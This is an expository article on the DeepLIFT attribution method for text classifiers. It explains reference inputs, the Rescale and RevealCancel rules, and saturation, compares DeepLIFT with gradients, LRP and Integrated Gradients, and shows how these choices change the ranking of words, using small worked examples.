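# Reference activations in DeepLIFT and how they change the ranking of words in a text

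## Scoring the words of a text, and where gradients mislead

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) explains a single prediction of a neural network by giving each part of the input a score for its share in the prediction. When the input is a text, the parts are words, and sorting them by score ranks them by importance. To compute the scores, DeepLIFT compares two runs of the network, one on the actual text and one on another input that the user picks as a point of comparison. This other input is the *reference input*, or reference (many papers call it the baseline). A neuron's *reference activation* is the value it takes when the network runs on the reference.

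Gradient methods, which are older and simpler than DeepLIFT, use only the actual text. They measure how fast the output would change if that input changed very slightly. Gradients and DeepLIFT can rank the same words differently, and DeepLIFT's own ranking can change when the user picks another reference.

### From words to a class score

A text classifier sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative reviews. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's *embedding*, a list of often several hundred numbers that represents the token to the network.

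Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, describe the remaining steps for a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the text. Each filter combines the embeddings of a few neighbouring words into one number at every position. The network keeps only the highest number each filter produces in the document. For each class, a final layer multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up to give the *class score*. The softmax function can turn these scores into probabilities that sum to one, but Arras and colleagues explain the score itself, before the softmax.

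Explaining a prediction means working backwards from the class score to the words. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, define an explanation method as a function that takes a text, a class and a position, and returns a number for the word at that position. For the text "great food" and the class "positive", the method might give "great" a higher number than "food". This ranking applies only to that text and class.

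A ranking should also be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what the model used rather than what a person finds plausible. Poerner and colleagues give the example of the surname "Kolstad" in a collection of newsgroup posts. The name appears 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a classifier probably learns it as a sign of that topic. A faithful ranking may well place it near the top, even though a human annotator did not mark it as relevant.

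The same scheme works for models that generate text if the next token replaces the class. For example, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes scores for the log-probability of a chosen token. Longer outputs are harder to explain because the method must run again for each generated token and, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes, noise can build up.

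### Gradients, and two ways of ordering words

The gradient of a class score is the list of its partial derivatives. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes as one number in one word's embedding changes. A word with an embedding of 300 numbers has 300 derivatives, but ranking words requires a single value per word.

One option is to take the length of the word's gradient vector (its L2 norm). Another is *gradient × input*, which multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products. For word t, with embedding numbers e and class score s:

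score(t) = Σ_d e_{t,d} × ∂s/∂e_{t,d}

In a linear model, this product is exactly what the word adds to the score. In a nonlinear network, it estimates how far the score would fall if the word's embedding went to zero, assuming the slope stays constant as the embedding shrinks.

An example is the review "slow but brilliant", scored for the class "positive". The numbers are invented, and each word's embedding has only two dimensions.

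| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Length of gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (2, −1) | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | −3 |
| but | (0.2, 0.1) | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 0.5 |
| brilliant | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |

A *signed ranking* keeps the plus and minus signs of gradient × input and orders the words from the one that most supports the class to the one that most opposes it: "brilliant", "but", "slow". A *magnitude ranking* drops the signs and orders the words from most to least influential in either direction: "slow", "brilliant", "but". Ranking by the length of the gradient puts "but" first because the class score is steep around it, although the word's embedding is so close to zero that it adds little. This case is plausible because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, according to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan,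 2017).

Without a sign, a score cannot show that a word is evidence against a class. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) compares squared gradients, which are never negative, with the signed scores of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the class score back through the layers. Both were applied to a convolutional network trained to recognise the topics of newsgroup posts. In one post, the word "ride" had a strongly negative LRP score for classes other than motorcycles, but its squared gradient for those classes was mildly positive.

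Arras and colleagues then deleted words from posts that the network had misclassified, starting with the words that scored lowest for the true class. Under LRP, the lowest-scoring words are evidence against the true class, and deleting them raised accuracy. Under squared gradients, the lowest-scoring words hardly matter, and deleting them had less effect than deleting words at random. Arras and colleagues attribute this result only partly to the sign of the scores, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

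### Saturation

Gradient × input keeps the sign, but it still relies on the slope at a single point. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which presents DeepLIFT in its current form, uses two small networks to show how this can go wrong.

In one network, the output y is the sum of two inputs, i₁ and i₂, capped at 1. In a text classifier, the inputs could represent two words of praise, say "superb" and "flawless", each with a value of 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. The output is then 0 with neither word and 1 with both. When both are present, the sum is 2, so a small change in either input doesn't change y. The gradient is therefore zero for both inputs, and so is gradient × input. Any filler word with a small positive gradient through another part of the network would rank above the two words that produced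 the prediction. Deleting one word at a time doesn't reveal their importance either, because the other word alone keeps y at 1.

This condition is called *saturation*. The unit's output has stopped changing with its input, and its gradient is at or near zero. Smooth functions can saturate too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1.

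Recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, control their memory with gates whose S-shaped functions are nearly flat at both ends. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), the preprint that introduced DeepLIFT, points out that a gate's gradient is therefore close to zero at very high or very low inputs, even though such inputs can matter a great deal.

Today's language models mostly rely on attention instead, which lets each position in a text collect information from other positions. A softmax turns attention scores into weights that sum to one. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that gradients can vanish here too. For example, three positions with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0 give an output of 1. If the attention score of one of the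 first two positions drops out, the softmax moves its weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only if both scores drop out.

The algebra bears this out. Let s stand for the attention weights and g for the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. The gradient with respect to the attention score at position j is then

s_j × Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

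and it shrinks towards zero when the positions with large weights have similar values of g. Strictly speaking this is cancellation rather than a flat unit, but an influential input ends up with almost no gradient all the same. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset.

Gradients also mislead when the softmax simply saturates. *AtP* (2024), a paper on tracing the behaviour of language models to their components, reports that gradient estimates miss important components for this reason. Its method calculates the actual difference in attention weight at the softmax and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. DeepLIFT also replaces gradients with differences, but throughout the network.

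### The jump at a threshold

Shrikumar and colleagues' other example is a single rectified linear unit (ReLU). The unit adds a constant, or bias, of −10 to its input x, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its output is therefore zero up to x = 10 and rises gradually after that.

At x = 9.99, the output and gradient × input are both 0. At x = 10.01, the output is 0.01, but the slope has switched from 0 to 1, so gradient × input assigns 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias. The two add up to the correct 0.01, but a ranking of words leaves out the bias and keeps the 10.01. Suppose that x depends on one word of a text and that another word has a steady score of 3. Raising x from 9.99 to 10.01 then moves the first word from well below the second to far above it, although the class score barely changes.

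### Important compared with what?

Both examples use the slope at one point in place of the change over some distance. The obvious fix is to measure the change itself, which requires a starting point, called the reference. Sarpong and Commey describe the reference as the answer to the question "Compared to what?". Sundararajan and colleagues draw a parallel with blame, since anyone who blames an event on a cause has in mind what would have happened without that cause.

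If the reference contains neither word of praise, the saturated network's output rises from 0 for the reference to 1 for the text, and DeepLIFT can divide this difference of 1 between the two words. For the ReLU, with a reference of x = 0, the difference in output is 0.01 at x = 10.01 and grows gradually as x increases. DeepLIFT passes these differences back through the network layer by layer, using its own rules in place of derivatives.

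To choose a reference, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For text, a common choice is to set all embeddings to zero. Gradient × input implicitly makes the same choice, because multiplying by the full embedding amounts to measuring the distance from zero. A plain gradient has no reference, which Shrikumar and colleagues regard as a limitation because it describes the output only near the actual input.

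### Two related methods

*Integrated Gradients*, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, also starts from a reference but keeps the ordinary gradient. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference x′ to the input x, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. For input number i of a network F:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), which is 0.993 for Sarpong and Commey's smooth function. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations, whereas DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass.

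*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for images. LRP distributes the class score itself, passing each neuron's share back to the neurons that feed it in proportion to what each supplied. Shrikumar and colleagues showed in their 2016 preprint that basic LRP gives the same result as gradient × input in networks built from ReLUs and similar units. In such networks, it therefore has the same problems with saturation and thresholds.

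### Where DeepLIFT came from

The 2016 preprint tested DeepLIFT on small photographs and simulated DNA sequences. The 2017 paper replaced the photographs with handwritten digits and added the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative influences on a neuron separately.

In the digit test, each method picked up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, whose removal should make the network classify one digit as another. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient × input, so the DeepLIFT paper suggests that saturation and threshold jumps are not common on digit images. Both failures can occur in any network with flat stretches and corners, but how often they change a ranking depends on the model and the data.

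The problems with gradients did appear in the DNA experiment, which trained a network to recognise short patterns inserted into random strings of 200 letters. As a stretch of DNA resembled a pattern more closely, its gradient × input score jumped at a certain point and then hardly rose further, so weak matches could receive too much importance. DeepLIFT also made errors. With its simpler Rescale rule, it sometimes missed a relevant pattern, as did gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this.

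Neither paper scored the words of a text. The preprint described DeepLIFT as able to handle the gated memory of recurrent networks, but the 2017 paper lists how to apply it to recurrent networks as an open question. It also leaves open how to compute a good reference from data, and how best to pass importance through units that take a maximum, such as those in the convolutional text classifier of Arras and colleagues.

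## How DeepLIFT passes differences back through a network

DeepLIFT runs the network on the text and on the reference, and stores every neuron's activation from both runs. A neuron's *difference from reference*, written Δ, is its activation on the text minus its activation on the reference.

DeepLIFT explains the difference between the network's output for the text and its output for the reference. If the class score is 4 for the text and 1 for the reference, DeepLIFT has 3 points to divide among the words. It first divides them among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then passes each neuron's share back to the layer before, and continues back to the input. A neuron's share of the output difference is its *contribution*.

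The network with two words of praise, whose output stops rising at 1, is small enough to work through by hand. It produces the cap with a ReLU, here called h:

| Neuron | On the text | On the reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ ("superb") | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| i₂ ("flawless") | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| u = 1 − i₁ − i₂ | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| h = max(0, u) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 1 | 0 | 1 |

h passes no gradient back because it is off on the text, but DeepLIFT can still use its difference of −1 because h was on for the reference.

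### Adding up to the difference

Shrikumar and colleagues require the contributions to add up to the output's difference from reference, a property they call *summation-to-delta*. For neurons x₁ to x_n and an output t, with C for contribution:

Σ_i C(x_i→t) = Δt

The neurons can be the input numbers or a hidden layer, as long as they are sufficient to compute t and none is redundant (Shrikumar et al., 2016 preprint). The contributions therefore add up to the same total at every layer on the way back.

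Summation-to-delta sets the sum of the contributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. In the example, contributions of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1, but so do 1 and 0, or 3 and −2. The division, and therefore the ranking of the words, depends on the rules that DeepLIFT applies at each unit.

To carry these rules across layers, DeepLIFT uses *multipliers*. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference from reference of the neuron that made it:

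m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

A derivative is the same kind of ratio for an infinitely small change in x, whereas a multiplier covers the whole distance from the reference to the text. Multipliers also combine in the way derivatives do. If x feeds the neurons y_j, and these feed t, then

m(x→t) = Σ_j m(x→y_j) × m(y_j→t)

Under this *chain rule for multipliers*, the contributions of the x's to t still add up to Δt. Because the contributions to each y_j add up to Δy_j, multiplying both sides by Δx and summing over all the x's turns the right-hand side into Σ_j Δy_j × m(y_j→t), which equals Δt.

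DeepLIFT could also pass the contributions themselves from layer to layer, but it would then have to divide by Δy at every neuron. The 2016 preprint uses multipliers instead because that division becomes numerically unstable when a neuron's difference is close to zero.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, y = b + Σ_i w_i x_i. The bias b is the same in both runs and cancels when one subtracts them, which leaves Δy = Σ_i w_i Δx_i. The *Linear rule* therefore uses the weight as the multiplier:

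m(x_i→y) = w_i

This is also the ordinary derivative, so DeepLIFT and gradient methods treat linear layers alike. They differ at the nonlinear units. A ReLU or a sigmoid has a single input, and summation-to-delta then leaves only one possible contribution, namely all of Δy. Dividing by Δx gives the *Rescale rule*:

m(x→y) = Δy / Δx

In the table, the multiplier from u to h is −1 / −2 = 0.5. The Linear rule gives a multiplier of −1 both from each word to u and from h to y. By the chain rule, each word's multiplier is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Each word differs from its reference by 1, so each contributes 0.5. These equal contributions add up to the output's difference of 1, whereas gradient × input gave both words zero.

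The rule also removes the jump at the threshold. For the ReLU with a bias of −10 and a reference of x = 0, the output at x = 10.01 is 0.01 above its reference value. The multiplier is 0.01 / 10.01, or about 0.001, and the contribution of x is 0.01, compared with 10.01 under gradient × input.

A unit that is off can also lower the output. In a small network in the 2016 preprint, a ReLU has an activation of 2 on the reference and 0 on the actual input, and the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Both inputs change from 0 to −1, and their contributions are about −0.13 and −0.27, in proportion to their weights. According to the documentation for *DeepLIFT*, Kundaje Lab's own software for the method, a negative contribution means that the input moved the output below its reference value. An input that hardly matters has a contribution near zero.

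If x is almost equal to its reference, Δy / Δx divides one tiny number by another. The ratio then approaches the derivative, so software can use the derivative instead. Captum's *DeepLift*, an implementation for PyTorch models, does this by default when the difference is below 10⁻¹⁰.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the Linear and Rescale rules together are equivalent to a slightly modified form of backpropagation. The backward pass uses Δoutput / Δinput in place of the derivative at each nonlinear unit and is otherwise unchanged. The final step multiplies the result for each input number by that number's difference from reference.

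This makes the method easy to add to existing software. Captum's code puts the text and the reference in one batch, runs the network once on both, and replaces the derivatives during the backward pass. It can also report the gap between the sum of the contributions and the difference in output. Under the two rules, that gap should be zero apart from rounding, so a large gap is a sign that some operation in the network has no suitable rule.

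### RevealCancel and the minimum of two inputs

The Rescale rule gives a nonlinear unit one multiplier, which applies to all the unit's inputs. This causes problems when some inputs push the unit up and others push it down. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the smaller of two inputs. In a text classifier, such a network could represent a phrase that counts only to the extent that both of its words are present.

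The network computes min(i₁, i₂) as i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂). Suppose i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 1, with a reference of 0 for both. The ReLU receives 3 − 1 = 2 and outputs 2, so its multiplier under Rescale is 1, and i₁ contributes 3 to that output while i₂ contributes −1. The last step subtracts the ReLU's output from i₁, so the total contribution of i₁ is 3 − 3 = 0 and that of i₂ is 0 − (−1) = 1.

Rescale thus gives all the credit to the smaller input, even though setting either input to 0 would make the output 0. It also makes the ranking unstable. With i₁ = 2.01 and i₂ = 2, the contributions are 0 and 2. If i₁ falls to 1.99, they become 1.99 and 0. The two words swap ranks, although the output changes by only 0.01. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients also give all the credit to the smaller input here.

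The *RevealCancel rule* keeps the upward and downward pushes apart. Let x be the input of a nonlinear unit y = f(x), with reference x⁰. The layer below supplies x as a weighted sum, and DeepLIFT adds up the positive terms w_iΔx_i as Δx⁺ and the negative ones as Δx⁻. It then works out how much each group changes the output, first on its own and then after the other group is already in place, and takes the average:

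Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

The groups now have separate multipliers, Δy⁺ / Δx⁺ and Δy⁻ / Δx⁻. Averaging over the possible orders in this way gives the *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. Here the players are the two groups, and each group's share is still divided among its inputs in proportion to their terms.

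In the example, Δx⁺ is 3 and Δx⁻ is −1. The positive group raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3 when added on its own, and from 0 to 2 when added after the negative group, so Δy⁺ is the average, 2.5. The negative group doesn't change the output on its own, because the ReLU is already at zero, but lowers it from 3 to 2 when added after the positive group, so Δy⁻ is −0.5. After the final subtraction, the contribution of i₁ is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and that of i₂ is also 0.5. In general, each input receives half of the minimum.

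RevealCancel needs an extra rule in the linear layers for hidden neurons whose positive and negative parts cancel, leaving a total difference of zero. A multiplier of zero would satisfy summation-to-delta but would pass nothing back through such a neuron. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore assign half the weight to the positive side and half to the negative side, so that both parts still pass contributions back.

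It is debatable whether the inputs to a minimum should share credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which they call the critical variable, while a full Shapley calculation gives half to each input. They consider preferring either result "somewhat subjective". Integrated Gradients has some support, since x₁ is the only input whose slight increase would raise the output. But a score of zero for x₂ is hard to defend in a ranking meant to show which words the prediction needed.

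### When Rescale is the better choice

RevealCancel can also pass importance through a unit that is off for both the text and the reference. For example, suppose a ReLU has a threshold of 10 and a reference input of 0, and some words in the text raise its input by 12 while others lower it by 8. The input is then 4, so the unit stays off and has no effect on the prediction. Rescale gives it a multiplier of 0. The positive group alone would have raised the output to 2, so RevealCancel assigns Δy⁺ = 1 and Δy⁻ = −1. If the rest of the network has a positive multiplier for this unit, the words that raised its input gain credit and the words that lowered it lose credit.

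Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale where input below a unit's threshold is just noise. In their DNA experiment, using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer gave the cleanest scores. They suspect that the convolutional units detect short patterns, so the input to a unit that does not fire carries no information. But on handwritten digits, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. The filters in a convolutional text classifier also detect short phrases, so the same combination might suit it too.

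The choice of rule often depends on the software. Kundaje Lab's package offers both Rescale and RevealCancel, and its default for genomics is a mixture of the two. RevealCancel is hard to implement by swapping derivatives, and the lab lists three other libraries, including Captum, that lack it. The lab also notes that Poerner and colleagues used only Rescale when they tested DeepLIFT on text. A published "DeepLIFT" ranking of words may therefore come from Rescale, which gives one word all the credit for a minimum.

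### Which score to explain

The output t can be a probability or the score from which the network computes it. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the score. A probability cannot exceed 1, so under summation-to-delta, strong inputs must share a fixed amount of contribution.

The 2016 preprint gives an example with a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns a single score into a probability. The score is x₁ + x₂, and both inputs have a reference of 0, so the reference probability is 0.5. With x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, the probability is practically 1, and x₁ contributes 0.5. With x₁ = x₂ = 100, the probability is still practically 1, and each input contributes 0.25, so the contribution of x₁ halves although x₁ has not changed. In both cases, x₁ contributes 100 to the score before the sigmoid.

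This matters most when comparing words across texts. Within a single text, the Rescale rule multiplies every contribution by the same positive number at the final sigmoid, so the ranking of the words stays the same.

With a softmax over several classes, the choice can change the order even within one text. A softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores, and adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. A word that raises all scores equally has therefore done nothing for the prediction, yet it has a large contribution to each score. Shrikumar and colleagues correct this by subtracting the word's mean contribution over all n classes:

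C′(x→c_i) = C(x→c_i) − (1/n) Σ_j C(x→c_j)

Suppose a classifier sorts posts into three topics. The word "today" contributes 4 to every topic's score, while "engine" contributes 2 to motorcycles and −1 to each of the other two. In the raw contributions to motorcycles, "today" ranks above "engine". The correction subtracts each word's mean contribution across the three topics, which is 4 for "today" and 0 for "engine". This leaves "today" with 0 and "engine" with 2, so "engine" ranks higher.

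Subtracting the mean from the weights that lead into the softmax gives the same result and changes no prediction. Kundaje Lab's documentation suggests this as an optional step, so two people who run DeepLIFT on the same model with the same reference can still get different rankings if only one of them does it.

### The same rule as LRP, with the reference subtracted

The formula of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) looks much like DeepLIFT's. Write z_ij = w_ij x_i for what neuron i supplies to neuron j, and R for the share, or relevance, that a neuron holds. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, basic LRP computes

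R_i = Σ_j [z_ij / (Σ_k z_kj + b_j)] × R_j

where b_j is the bias of neuron j. DeepLIFT with Rescale subtracts from each z its value on the reference:

R_i = Σ_j [(z_ij − z⁰_ij) / Σ_k (z_kj − z⁰_kj)] × R_j

The starting point likewise changes from the class score to the class score minus its value on the reference. The bias disappears from DeepLIFT's formula because it is the same in both runs.

In the threshold unit, subtracting the reference cancels the bias. At x = 10.01, the unit receives 10.01 from x and −10 from the bias, and its relevance is 0.01. LRP assigns x the fraction 10.01 / 0.01 of that relevance, so x receives 10.01. DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 assigns x the fraction 10.01 / 10.01, so x receives 0.01.

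Ancona and colleagues proved that the two methods coincide if the reference is zero, the network has no biases, and every nonlinear function outputs 0 for an input of 0, as a ReLU does. All reference activations are then zero, so subtracting them changes nothing.

When these conditions don't hold, LRP can fail badly. In Ancona and colleagues' formulation, it replaces the derivative at each unit with the unit's output divided by its input. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 when its input is 0.01, so the ratio is about 50. With a reference input of 0, DeepLIFT's ratio is 0.25, the sigmoid's average slope between the two inputs. In tests on digit classifiers built with sigmoids, Ancona and colleagues found that LRP concentrated its scores on a few pixels and failed to give meaningful results.

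### How close DeepLIFT comes to Integrated Gradients

For a single nonlinear unit fed by a weighted sum, Integrated Gradients gives exactly the Rescale score. Let z be the weighted sum and f the nonlinear function. On the straight path from the reference to the text, z also moves in a straight line, from z⁰ to z⁰ + Δz, and

IG_i = Δx_i × ∫₀¹ w_i f′(z⁰ + αΔz) dα = w_i Δx_i × Δf / Δz

The last expression is the Linear rule followed by the Rescale rule. If a network has one layer of such units and adds up their outputs with fixed weights, both methods add up the units' scores, so they still agree.

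With more layers, DeepLIFT repeats this step at each one. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) proves that Rescale matches Integrated Gradients at any single layer and describes DeepLIFT as "a layerwise Integrated Gradients". The paper uses a Taylor expansion, which rewrites a function as a sum of terms, each a product of the inputs' differences from reference. A term with only one input belongs to that input. When a term combines several inputs, both methods divide the credit in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets two thirds of x₁²x₂ and x₂ gets one third.

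According to *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023), RevealCancel instead gives the positive and negative groups half each of a term that combines inputs from both. If x₁ pushes the unit up and x₂ pushes it down, each receives half of x₁²x₂.

The 2023 paper also counts Rescale among the methods that divide effects faithfully, because it gives no credit to uninvolved inputs and distributes the whole effect. This result applies to one layer at a time and assumes smooth functions in place of ReLUs. The paper's numerical checks did not include DeepLIFT.

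Across several layers, the two methods can give different results. Integrated Gradients follows one straight line in input space, but the hidden layers' activations usually follow bent paths as the input moves along it. DeepLIFT in effect draws a new straight line at each layer, from that layer's reference activations to its actual ones. It uses only the two end points, so it doesn't account for any bends between them.

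Ancona and colleagues measured how much this matters. They set random groups of inputs to zero and checked how well the change in output matched the sum of each group's scores. On image classifiers, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients gave very similar results, and Ancona and colleagues call DeepLIFT a "good (and faster) approximation" in practice. They also tested a shallow classifier of film reviews, but that network was so close to linear that all the methods agreed, including gradient × input, so this test offers little evidence about deeper text models.

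The approximation failed in a second review classifier, a recurrent network whose gates multiply activations together. Ancona and colleagues explain the failure with the function max(0, x₁ − 1) × max(0, x₂). It equals 2 × 2 = 4 when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, and 0 at the reference, where both inputs are 0. Their version of DeepLIFT used the ordinary derivative for the product, so each factor's multiplier is the other factor, 2. This gives x₁ a contribution of 3 × ⅔ × 2 = 4 and x₂ a contribution of 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The total is 8, twice the actual difference in output. Integrated Gradients gives about 2.67 and 1.33, which add up to 4.

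The derivative at the product causes the problem. Neither the Linear nor the Rescale rule was designed for multiplying two activations, so this operation needs its own rule. Gated recurrent networks and attention both contain many such multiplications.

### Two networks with the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT on more general grounds. They argue that a method should give inputs the same scores in any two networks that produce the same output for every input, even if the networks are built differently. They call this requirement *implementation invariance*. Gradients and Integrated Gradients meet it, but DeepLIFT and LRP do not.

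Their counterexample consists of two small networks:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The networks subtract the 1 at different places. This changes the value inside the outer bracket only when x₁ is below 1, and both outputs are then 0, so f and g always give the same output. Both equal 1 for x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and both equal 0 for a reference of zeros.

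In f, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier under Rescale is ½. The inner ReLUs have multipliers of 1. In g, the outer ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1 and its multiplier is 1. The output of the inner ReLU for x₁ rises by 2 when x₁ rises by 3, so its multiplier is ⅔.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) on f | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) on g | 2 | −1 |
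| Integrated Gradients on either | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Both DeepLIFT results add up to 1, but they can rank words differently. If a third word contributed 1.8 in both networks, it would rank above x₁ in f and below x₁ in g.

The discrepancy in g arises because the outer ReLU is off for the first half of the straight line from the reference to the input, but DeepLIFT treats it as on throughout. Along that line, the ReLU's input first falls from 0 to −⅓ and then rises to 1. DeepLIFT uses only the end points, 0 and 1.

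Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not in general for ratios of finite differences. In a chain of units with one input each, the ratios cancel and the rule holds exactly. It fails where units combine several inputs, as the outer ReLU does here. DeepLIFT's chain rule for multipliers is still consistent with summation-to-delta in such cases, but the resulting contributions depend on which intermediate neurons the network has.

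The problem can arise outside constructed examples. A network usually has more parameters than its function requires, so two training runs could end with different weights but the same function. The way a programmer writes an operation can also matter. Captum has a special rule for PyTorch's built-in minimum, and in the earlier example with inputs 3 and 1, that rule gives 0.5 to each input. If the model instead computes the minimum as i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂), Captum applies Rescale to the ReLU, and the smaller input receives the whole contribution.

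The argument for using DeepLIFT anyway is that it needs only one backward pass per reference, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues used up to 1,000 gradient calculations for Integrated Gradients on a translation model. In its documentation, Kundaje Lab cites Ancona and colleagues' finding that the two methods agree closely and reports the same from its own work. The lab adds that DeepLIFT saves more computation when one compares each input with many references, as in Deep-SHAP. With 100 references and 50 steps per reference, Integrated Gradients requires 5,000 gradient calculations for a single text, while DeepLIFT requires 100 backward passes.

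According to this reply, the objection is correct, and the dependence on internal structure is an approximation error. That is reasonable for ranking words in many texts with one fixed model, where a user can run Integrated Gradients on a sample to estimate the error. It is less convincing for comparing separately trained models, because a word's DeepLIFT rank may differ between two models even if they compute the same function.

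## From neurons to a ranked list of words

DeepLIFT gives a contribution to every number in every word's embedding, and a ranking has to combine these into one score per word.

Text enters the software as a list of positions in a vocabulary, and the difference between word 812 and word 640 means nothing. The calculation therefore has to start at the next step, the embeddings. PyHealth, a Python library for predictive models of health records, converts the tokens of both the input and the reference into embeddings before it runs DeepLIFT. Captum offers a variant, LayerDeepLift, that a user can attach to the embedding layer.

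### One score per word

The score of word t is the sum of the contributions of its embedding numbers:

score(t) = Σ_d m_{t,d} × (e_{t,d} − e⁰_{t,d})

Here m is the multiplier from one number in a word's embedding to the class score, and e⁰ is the embedding at the same position in the reference. If the reference embeddings are all zero, the formula looks like gradient × input with multipliers in place of derivatives.

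Because the formula only adds up contributions, summation-to-delta carries over to words. Suppose that the class score is 4 for a text and 1 for the reference. The scores of all the words then add up to 3, as in this invented example with two-dimensional embeddings:

| Word | Embedding minus reference | Multipliers | Contributions | Sum | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (3, 1) | 4 | 3.2 |
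| plot | (2, −2) | (2, 1.75) | (4, −3.5) | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| dull | (1, −1) | (−1, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | −1.5 | 1.1 |

The last column replaces the sum with a norm, the length of the vector of contributions. This ranks "plot" first, although its two contributions almost cancel and together raise the class score by only 0.5. The norm also doesn't show that "dull" lowers the class score, and the three norms no longer add up to 3.

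Captum can also return the multipliers instead of the contributions. Like plain gradients, multipliers measure the effect per unit of difference and don't account for how far the word is from its reference.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two investments, one of $100,000 that grows by a factor of 1.05 and one of $1,000 that grows by a factor of 10. An extra dollar would grow more in the second investment, but the first supplies $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. The second investment therefore ranks first by multiplier but last by contribution. Contributions are usually the better choice for explaining a prediction the model has already made.

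### Words made of several tokens

Many models split rare or long words into pieces, each with its own embedding and score. Adding the scores of the pieces gives the word's score and keeps the text's total score unchanged. Suppose "unforgettable" consists of three pieces with scores of 1.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The word then scores 2.1 and ranks above a one-piece word that scores 1.5. Averaging the scores would give 0.7 and taking the highest would give 1.2, so either method would reverse the order.

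For a magnitude ranking, the signed scores of a word's pieces should be added before taking the absolute value. If "un" scores −3 and "interesting" scores 1, "uninteresting" scores −2 and has a magnitude of 2. Dropping the signs before adding would give 4.

Summing also has a drawback, because each piece can bring its own approximation error, and these errors may build up in a word with many pieces. But averaging divides a word's influence by its number of pieces, which depends only on the tokeniser. That is hard to justify when the aim is to measure how much the whole word contributed.

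Models also add tokens that are not words, such as markers for the start and end of a text. If the reference has the same marker in the same place as the text, the marker's embedding is the same in both and its score is zero. Otherwise the marker can receive part of the total, in which case the scores in a list that shows only words will not add up to the difference in class score.

### Gates in recurrent networks

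The formula assumes that DeepLIFT can compute the multipliers all the way back to the embeddings. In a recurrent network, this requires an additional rule. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type, updates each number in its memory at every word:

c_t = f_t × c_{t−1} + i_t × g_t

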